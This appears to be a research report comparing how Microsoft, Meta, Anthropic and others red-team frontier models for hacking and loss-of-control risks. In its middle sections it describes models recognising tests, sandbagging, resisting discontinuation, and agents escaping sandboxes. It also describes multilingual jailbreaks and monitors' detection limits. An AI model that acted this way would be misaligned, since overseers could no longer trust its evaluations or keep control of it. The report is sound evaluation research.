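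The levels also leave a gap between "a few hours" and "several days", where a model that can do one full day's work, but no more, would fall. METR's tasks come largely from software, while the high level requires a range of general tasks unless the model can do nearly all coding. Hong's finding that models fell short of an employee's standard is relevant to the general-task condition but provides little evidence about the coding condition.

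The critical level concerns all of AI research, so no set of tasks covers it. An evaluator would have to combine tests like Meta's with evidence from inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic. Even if the pace of research there doubled, that wouldn't show that a model can do the whole job without people.

In February 2026, Microsoft had no risk levels for loss of control. The first version of its framework, a year earlier, didn't track this danger. The update added it to the list and defined it, but Microsoft said it was still researching how to test for it before release and how much risk to accept. A Microsoft evaluator with a worrying result therefore had no published standard for deciding whether to rate the model's risk as high.

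### Why a disposition is harder to test than a skill

If a model captures a flag once, it has shown that it can, and if it fails, the evaluator can try harder to elicit the skill. She can't test a model's disposition by eliciting the behavior. If she tells an agent that manages servers to switch off the logs and it does, she learns that it follows instructions, but not whether it would have switched them off unasked.

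The red teamer has to create a situation in which the agent might tamper with the logs without being prompted, then watch what it does. If the agent leaves the logs alone, it may be trustworthy, but it may also have recognised the test or had no reason to misbehave. The test also differs from real use, where the agent would run for longer, with more access and perhaps alongside other agents.

Meta tests what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. On the Agentic Misalignment benchmark, Muse Spark scored 47.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The zeros are reassuring only if those two models would behave equally well in a situation they believed was real. Meta reports that Muse Spark showed some tendency to protect itself and resist being discontinued in artificial settings, but judges this acceptable.

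### Models that recognise a test

To see how well models can spot a test, Meta showed them tasks from its own evaluations and asked whether each was part of a safety or alignment evaluation. The table shows how often they correctly said yes.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 33% | 56% | 91% |
| Cyber | 36% | 41% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 66% | 32% | 98% |
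| All tasks | 43% | 44% | 90% |

Muse Spark identified loss-of-control tests as tests far more often than the others, and its output gave their "contrived crisis scenarios" as the reason. This is a problem because a disposition test depends on the model treating the situation as real. Recognition matters less in a hacking test, because the model still has to solve the puzzle.

Every task in the table came from an evaluation, so a model that called everything a test would score 100%. Gemini may be very good at recognising tests, or it may just be quick to suspect them. To tell the difference, an evaluator would also have to give it ordinary tasks and count how often it mistook them for tests.

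Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking of it unprompted. Meta found that Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested during its tests of dangerous capabilities, but mentioned it much more often during some alignment tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had seen in any model.

Meta then looked for signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model. Most of the cases involved outside tests whose materials were public, which is a reason to keep new tests private, as evaluators already do with some hacking tasks. But a private test can still look artificial, and making one look real takes detailed knowledge of the work it imitates. Security testers have some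 practice at this, because red teams have to make fake documents, such as invoices, that convince the employees who handle real ones.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. It could make the other evaluations unreliable too, since a model that deliberately fails to capture a flag looks the same in the results as one that is unable to capture it.

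Meta says that a model can hide its abilities from testers only if it recognises the test, decides to hold back, does so successfully and escapes detection. Muse Spark was able to do badly on chemical and biological questions while answering general ones normally when Meta told it to. Even when the model knew it was being monitored, a simple monitor caught it more than 90% of the time and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases.

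If sandbagging is rare, a monitor with those rates would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model holds back on one answer in 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, a monitor that catches 90% of cases and has a 5% false alarm rate would find 90 of the 100 deliberate failures, but it would also flag about 5,000 honest answers. Someone would have to review all the alarms, and fewer than one in 50 would be real.

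Meta then tested whether Muse Spark would hold back without being told to. It gradually gave the model stronger reasons to do so and looked for lower scores or signs of a strategy in the model's written reasoning. It found little evidence of either. The model's scores on chemical and biological tests were also about as high as expected from its general ability.

These checks make crude sandbagging unlikely. They can't rule out that a model is holding back just enough for its scores to look normal, and Meta acknowledges that no test of behaviour alone can. In one answer, Muse Spark described a biology evaluation as "a threat to my interests and continued operation". Meta gives this as an example of the model connecting an evaluation to its own interests without an explicit prompt. The answer shows that the model can reason this way, but it is weak evidence that the model acts on such reasoning.

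Apollo Research believes its results neither confirm nor rule out a link between Muse Spark's awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance.

METR had faced the same problem with GPT-5 in 2025. An AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. Both kinds of evidence depend on what the developer provides and on the assumption that a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer. Machine-learning researchers are better placed than security testers to examine that assumption.

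### How far the insider comparison goes

Security teams have long dealt with employees who misuse their access, and Sinha and colleagues offered such insiders as the nearest parallel to an AI system that works against its owner. The comparison fits because both already have passwords and permission to use the company's systems. Microsoft mentions insiders only as people who might steal its models, but some of the same defences would also work against an AI agent.

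As in a hacking test, a company can limit the agent's access and keep the logs out of its reach. It can also require a person to approve dangerous commands, and plant a password that nobody has a reason to use, so that any attempt to use it raises an alarm. A red team can then simulate a disloyal agent, either by writing the agent's commands or by telling the agent to hide something, and see whether the defenders notice.

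This kind of exercise measures whether the company would catch a misbehaving agent. The result is useful even if nobody knows how likely the agent is to misbehave, so the exercise avoids the hardest problem in testing a disposition. Outside evaluators have already used security-style red teaming on a developer's monitoring of its own agents, so some of security red teams' experience carries over to loss of control.

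The comparison between a model and a rogue employee is weaker on motives. Investigators look for debts, grievances or bribes, and the threat of dismissal or prison deters many employees. A model has no salary or criminal record, and it may switch off logging because its training rewarded making servers faster. Anticipating that requires an understanding of how the model was trained.

The number of agents also matters. An employer rarely has to worry that hundreds of employees will misbehave in the same way on the same day, but copies of one model share its faults, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Systems that detect unusual behaviour also need a record of normal behaviour, and a new version of the model can make that record out of date overnight.

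In other ways a model is easier to investigate than a person. An evaluator can put it in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and compare the results. She can also read its written reasoning, though this may be incomplete.

A company that catches an employee using the planted password can dismiss him, but a developer whose model uses it will probably retrain the model. The new version may have learned to leave the logs alone or only to recognise planted passwords, and repeating the same test won't show which.

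## How Microsoft and other organisations have staffed and run these tests

In July 2026, Microsoft's AI Red Team tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model Microsoft had trained to find and fix flaws in software. Security is the team's own field, so if a security background helps a team evaluate AI, it should have helped here. *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), Microsoft's model card (a developer's public summary of a model and its tests), describes what the team did.

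The model is small, using only 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time. Approved customers can use it only inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which many AI agents search code for flaws. Microsoft trained it to do defensive work, such as patching bugs, and to avoid offensive work, such as deploying malware.

### Four kinds of test on one model

The red team's assessment had four parts:

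1. The team ran benchmarks on writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits, and carrying out long tasks with many steps. The test network had no access to the internet or to Microsoft's live systems.
2. An automated system that used PyRIT attacked the model's safeguards. It drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations and adapted its attacks as it went.
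3. Microsoft's security experts tried to draw out the model's abilities by hand. They also put it to work in realistic security tasks alongside people, to see whether several of its answers could add up to something more dangerous.
4. An outside organisation, which Microsoft doesn't name, made its own assessment.

This testing goes well beyond a penetration test. The benchmarks and some of the expert testing assess the model as an attacker, which security testers have the least practice doing. The realistic scenarios draw most on their experience, because people who have carried out intrusions know which pieces of an attack are useful together. Isolating the network was sensible, although OpenAI's sandboxes also had no direct internet connection when its agents broke out of them that same month.

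### Zero on one test and 96% on another

The card gives the following scores for the model working alone, in a light harness that let it use a command line. Microsoft doesn't say whether these scores come from the red team's benchmarking or from the model's developers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Threat intelligence | 0.553 |
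| CyberSecEval 4 | Malware analysis | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The whole process of automated flaw-finding | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Building working exploits for ordinary programs, browsers and the Linux core | 0 in all three categories |

These scores come from a weak attacker. OpenAI had reported a score of 90% on CVE-Bench for GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier, though on a version of the benchmark with known faults, and Claude Opus 4.6 had captured 36 flags in ExploitGym.

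MAI-Cyber-1-Flash looks far stronger inside MDASH. When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with it, the system's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. That is about 113 more of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws, and it cut failures by nearly two-thirds.

Part of the explanation is that CyberGym only requires a model to trigger a flaw, while ExploitGym requires a working exploit. So a system can do very well on CyberGym without being able to take over a computer. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, a vice president of security research who worked on MDASH, says his group is still working on turning findings into exploits automatically.

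MDASH also does much of the work that a lone model would have to do itself. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system of more than 100 specialised agents. Some propose flaws, others argue for and against each proposal, and others build an input to prove that the flaw is real. In one case, the evidence for a Windows flaw was spread over six source files. The strongest clue was that code elsewhere handled the same situation correctly, and MDASH's agents look for such contrasts.

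Security specialists can add knowledge that a model is unlikely to have. For one Windows component, they wrote a plugin that builds a log file in the right internal format, which let the agents prove flaws they would otherwise only have suspected. MDASH had already scored 88.45% in May using generally available models, about five points ahead of the next system on the leaderboard. Microsoft concluded that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input".

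Nobody outside Microsoft can work out how much the new model contributed, because the company gives no CyberGym score for the model alone and no ExploitGym score for MDASH. It also doesn't say which jobs the other 20% of the models kept. If a larger model still did the hardest reasoning, the new, smaller model may have helped mainly by doing the routine work well.

Refusals could explain some of the low scores. Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the release version, which had been trained to avoid offensive tasks. The red team and the developers had also agreed on a cautious setting, so merely ambiguous requests may trigger the safeguards. A zero on ExploitGym could mean that the model can't write exploits, that it refuses to, or that the light harness limited it. The difference matters because a criminal who stole the model could try to train the refusals away.

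### What the model card leaves out

Microsoft doesn't give the number of attempts behind any of these scores. One run through CVE-Bench's 40 tasks can only produce a multiple of 0.025, so a score of 0.314 means Microsoft averaged several runs or used a different set of tasks. Either 11 successes in 35 attempts or 157 in 500 would be reported as 0.314. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 49% with 35 attempts and from about 27% to 36% with 500.

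The zero scores have the same problem. If Microsoft ran each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks once, a weak model that averages three flags per run of the full set would still score zero about one time in 20, so a zero doesn't rule out some ability.

The card has no comparison with human testers either, and no results for the four areas the red team benchmarked. It doesn't give the share of automated attacks that got past the safeguards, so the million conversations show how much testing was done but not how well the safeguards worked.

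Microsoft also does not give the model a risk level under its own framework. The framework's full assessment applies only to models with frontier-level general ability, which a small specialised model may well lack. But general screening is most likely to miss hacking ability in specialised models.

Microsoft reports only that the outside review produced "no critical-severity findings". This is how a penetration tester reports on a product, not an estimate of how well the model can hack. The owner learns that nothing needs fixing at once, but not whether there were less severe problems, what the reviewers tried or how long they spent.

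### A general model with a narrower set of tests

A month earlier, Microsoft had published the technical report on a much larger model, *MAI-Thinking-1*. It is a general reasoning model from Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models. In blind-style comparisons of everyday answers, human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and preferred Sonnet in 45%.

Microsoft AI's own red teamers did most of the testing. The group included safety researchers and outside annotators whom the division had screened for skill at writing adversarial prompts. Over 15 rounds, they tried to get the model to break its content rules in more than 2,170 scenarios of five to ten turns each. The AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately, focusing on automated attacks, misuse of code and hacking skills, mental-health harms, and languages other than English.

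The independent testers found that requests the model reliably refused in English could get answers in Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer and other languages. They also found that the model was vulnerable to an attack program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the promising ones. The developers turned both findings into training data. Successful attacks fell by roughly 22% across the most urgent categories from all the red teaming.

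All of this tests safeguards. Microsoft AI excluded structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift from the scope of the release. The table compares the two models.

| Area | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hacking benchmarks, attacks on safeguards, expert testing and an outside review | Whether the model refuses harmful requests about code and hacking |
| Biological | Training to forget weapons content, but no published test | Whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
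| Autonomy | Long tasks and tool use in security work, but no published results | Coding scores, published as a sign of quality; no agentic tool use in the internal red teaming |

The same red team worked on both models, so its background can't explain why only one got a cyber capability evaluation. The difference came from decisions about what each test was for. Microsoft may have judged that MAI-Thinking-1 was less capable than frontier models, in which case Microsoft's framework wouldn't require the deeper tests, but the technical report gives no reason. The company did more testing before a public preview in August and may have filled some of the gaps then.

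Microsoft AI was also much more precise about jailbreaks than Microsoft was about hacking. It built a set of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts and published success rates with confidence intervals, so the company evidently has people who know how to report a measurement. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked 26.8% of the time on MAI-Thinking-1, compared with 25.1% to 32.3% for three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures for those three models include their providers' filters, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to Microsoft's model.

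### Where Microsoft looked for help

Microsoft gives some of its testing to outside organisations. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), over the past year it worked with ten firms that have general experience of AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft therefore sought outside expertise in cyber as well as biology, although it has several security teams of its own.

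The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before, which fits the figure of 67 that DIGIT gave for 2024. Other staff run Microsoft's standard measurements. They recently added benchmarks for biology research and AI agents to an internal testing platform, and gave more attention to offensive hacking. Microsoft may therefore have results on dangerous capabilities that don't appear in its model cards.

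In May 2026, Microsoft signed agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that testing for national security risks depends on technical, scientific and security expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and more repeatable methods for adversarial testing with CAISI, and to study with AISI how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them.

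"Uniquely" is probably too strong, since Microsoft also pays private firms for advice on the same kinds of weapons. The word is more plausible for secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon and where they get stuck, which a company can't collect for itself. Even so, the admission is striking from a company with decades of security experience, and it covers methods of measurement as well as knowledge of weapons.

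The External Red Team Alliance followed on 27 July, the day Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Siva Kumar writes that many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce. Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join particular red-team operations.

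The university money comes without conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but means Microsoft can't count on them to produce the evaluations it lacks. The network of specialists is more likely to fill gaps in the red team's work, though Siva Kumar gives no examples of operations its members have joined.

Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a research group that specialises in measurement methods from social science rather than in breaking into systems, found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics. It found similar gaps when one AI model judges another's answers, as PyRIT allows. Microsoft says such methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

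### The people behind MDASH

The Autonomous Code Security group, which built MDASH, is separate from the AI Red Team. Microsoft says several of the group's members came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the $29.5 million contest, in which contestants had to build systems that find and patch software flaws without human help.

Kim, also a professor at Georgia Tech, led many of his current and former doctoral students in the contest, along with other professors. Over two years, they used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model alone. He and several teammates then joined Microsoft, where he now leads a new laboratory for offensive security research. Microsoft quotes him as saying they went from design to working product in six months, which he credits to the company's data, computing power and engineers.

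The testers' background in academic security research shows in how they tested MDASH. They used a piece of Windows software that Microsoft had never published, to rule out memorised answers. It contained 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted for job interviews with security researchers. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people had since reported. It found 96% of 28 flaws in one component and all seven in the other. Finding all seven is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%, because the sample is so small. Microsoft says these results don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

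The group also examined its failures on CyberGym. Of the attempts where agents looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% involved vague descriptions that named no function or file. In other cases, the agents had worked out the flaw but wrote the input in a format the benchmark didn't accept. The MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card needs this kind of analysis, which in this case came from security people. Experience in designing experiments seems to have mattered more here than whether the group came from security or AI research.

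Kim's group also helped to train MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by advising on the practice environments and supplying data from past scans of Microsoft's software. This probably made the model better at its job inside MDASH, but it gives little reason to expect high scores on exploits. The group's involvement also made the red team useful as an independent check, since the red team hadn't built the system.

### Who does this work elsewhere

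The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compares nine developers. Seven outside experts graded them on evidence collected up to 3 June. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ and Meta got a D+. The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon. The table shows how each of the four companies tested one recent model for hacking ability.

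| Developer and model | Main tests | Repeated attempts | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Puzzles, known flaws, exploits for the Firefox browser | Five for each of 50 kinds of Firefox crash | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Puzzles, web flaws, 15 simulated networks, a search for flaws in well-protected software | 16 for each network | Irregular, CAISI, AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 challenges in four skills, plus a newer set of complete attacks | Not given in the index | Unnamed |
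| Meta, Muse Spark | Puzzles, known flaws, complete attacks, online scams | 20 for each of Irregular's challenges | Irregular, Charlemagne Labs |

Anthropic's job notice *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* describes the Frontier Red Team as a small technical research team within the company's policy organisation. Newton Cheng leads its cyber work. His profile from MATS, a research training programme, is titled *Newton Cheng* and lists his interests as modelling cyber threats, building realistic evaluations and improving the science of measuring what models can do. Threat modelling is a traditional security skill, but the other two interests are about measurement.

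The team gets much of its security expertise from partners. For Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), it worked with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on tests ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks. Anthropic's academic partners also helped develop Incalmo, a set of tools that lets language models attack realistic networks.

Anthropic enters Claude in human hacking competitions to compare it with people. Some are for school students, and others offer large prizes to experts. In one, teams defend a network against live attackers, a task that most AI benchmarks leave out. Microsoft's model card lacks a human comparison, which the company could get at little cost by entering its model in similar competitions.

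Working with specialists hasn't always kept Anthropic's tests safe. Anthropic reports four incidents in cyber evaluations that the same partner built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious. AISI has reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

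The incidents also affected Anthropic's view of its models. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, partly because of how models behaved in recent cyber evaluations.

**OpenAI** listed its Preparedness group among several safety teams for the index. It tested a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals as well as one close to the release version. This helps to distinguish inability from refusal, a distinction that Microsoft's ExploitGym result leaves unclear.

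Google DeepMind developed its 50 challenges with an outside partner and based them on real-world attacks. It let outside evaluators of Gemini 3.1 Pro use the model more than ordinary customers can, but still limited their use. For biology, it drew on early results from a laboratory trial by an outside firm, Panoplia Laboratories.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists two teams as its authors, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and the other for AI security. The teams hired Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio for biological and chemical risks, and Charlemagne Labs to study how AI could make scams cheaper.

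Meta's teams explain their cyber tests in enough detail for a reader to judge them. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench's puzzles in a single attempt and 82.2% within 30 attempts. It could submit up to 100 flags per attempt, and allowing only one flag would have lowered the single-attempt score by 5.6 points. An AI reviewer checked every success for cheating, people checked the suspicious ones, and Meta marked solutions copied from the internet as wrong.

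Meta also tested its harness on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 72.2% on CyberGym, compared with the 66.6% Anthropic had reported. If both companies ran the whole benchmark, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so Meta's harness probably suited Opus slightly better than Anthropic's did. Muse Spark scored only 43.5% with the same harness. Because the harness worked well for Opus, Meta had good reason to attribute most of Muse Spark's lower score to the model itself.

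**Irregular**, a security firm, tested Muse Spark in a way that shows security specialists can carry out measurements as well as attacks. It used its own harness and ran each challenge 20 times. The model solved 19 of 27 single-skill challenges at least once, but never completed any of the ten full attacks. For any one of those attacks, 20 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 14% per attempt. Meta repeated the tests with a simpler harness and found no significant difference, which makes a faulty setup less likely.

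AISI combines researchers with hired security expertise. David Krueger, one of its founding research directors, is an academic who works on AI alignment, and outside security specialists helped with its hardest cyber range. Anthropic ran its own evaluations of Claude Opus 5 and also had AISI test the model on cyber ranges.

Amazon's best-documented dangerous-capability test is the weapons study it ran with Nemesys Insights, which contains little about who tests its models for hacking. Meta lists Amazon's Nova models among those whose developers use Cybench, a shared set of puzzles, but this gives no information about the staff who run it.

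### What explains the better tests?

A security background is a poor guide to how much these organisations report about their tests. Microsoft's red team and Irregular both have strong security backgrounds, yet the number of attempts is reported for Irregular's tests of Muse Spark but not for Microsoft's tests of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Anthropic's research team has published more about its cyber tests than Microsoft's security team has. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and AISI all bring in outside security specialists, so the comparison can't show that a team could manage without them.

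Hiring the right individuals seems to matter more. Kim and his colleagues helped Microsoft build a leading flaw-finding system within months, and they tested it carefully. But they joined a company with enormous resources, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from their skill and how much from Microsoft's money. They were also measuring how useful a tool is to defenders, which is different from deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

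Outside testers can learn only what their access to the model allows, but access alone doesn't guarantee fuller published results. Microsoft owns MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and could have published scores for a version with fewer refusals, but it published scores only for the release version.

A limited budget does not explain the gaps in Microsoft's card well, because a model with 5 billion active parameters is cheap to run and stating how many runs a score includes adds no expense.

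A test's purpose may best explain the differences in how results were reported. Microsoft gave confidence intervals for jailbreaks and carefully analysed MDASH's failures, but did neither for its cyber model's ability as an attacker. The quality of reporting varies as much within Microsoft as between companies. Microsoft needed its jailbreak tests to show that safeguards work and its MDASH tests to persuade security engineers. It needed the model card to support the release of a restricted product, and a list of checks and a reassuring outside verdict may have seemed enough for that.

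This conclusion is tentative because it rests on what a few organisations chose to publish about tests of different models at different times. A company may run excellent tests and keep the results private, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on openness. The best-documented companies also tend to have the strongest models, the most money and the most outside testers, so the possible causes are hard to separate.

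In a fairer comparison, a security-derived team and a team of AI researchers would get the same model, harness, computing budget and time. Organisers could then compare each team's estimate of the model's ability with a good independent one, perhaps from a much longer evaluation. They could repeat this with a biological or autonomy test to see whether the security team fell further behind. None of the organisations described here has published such an experiment.
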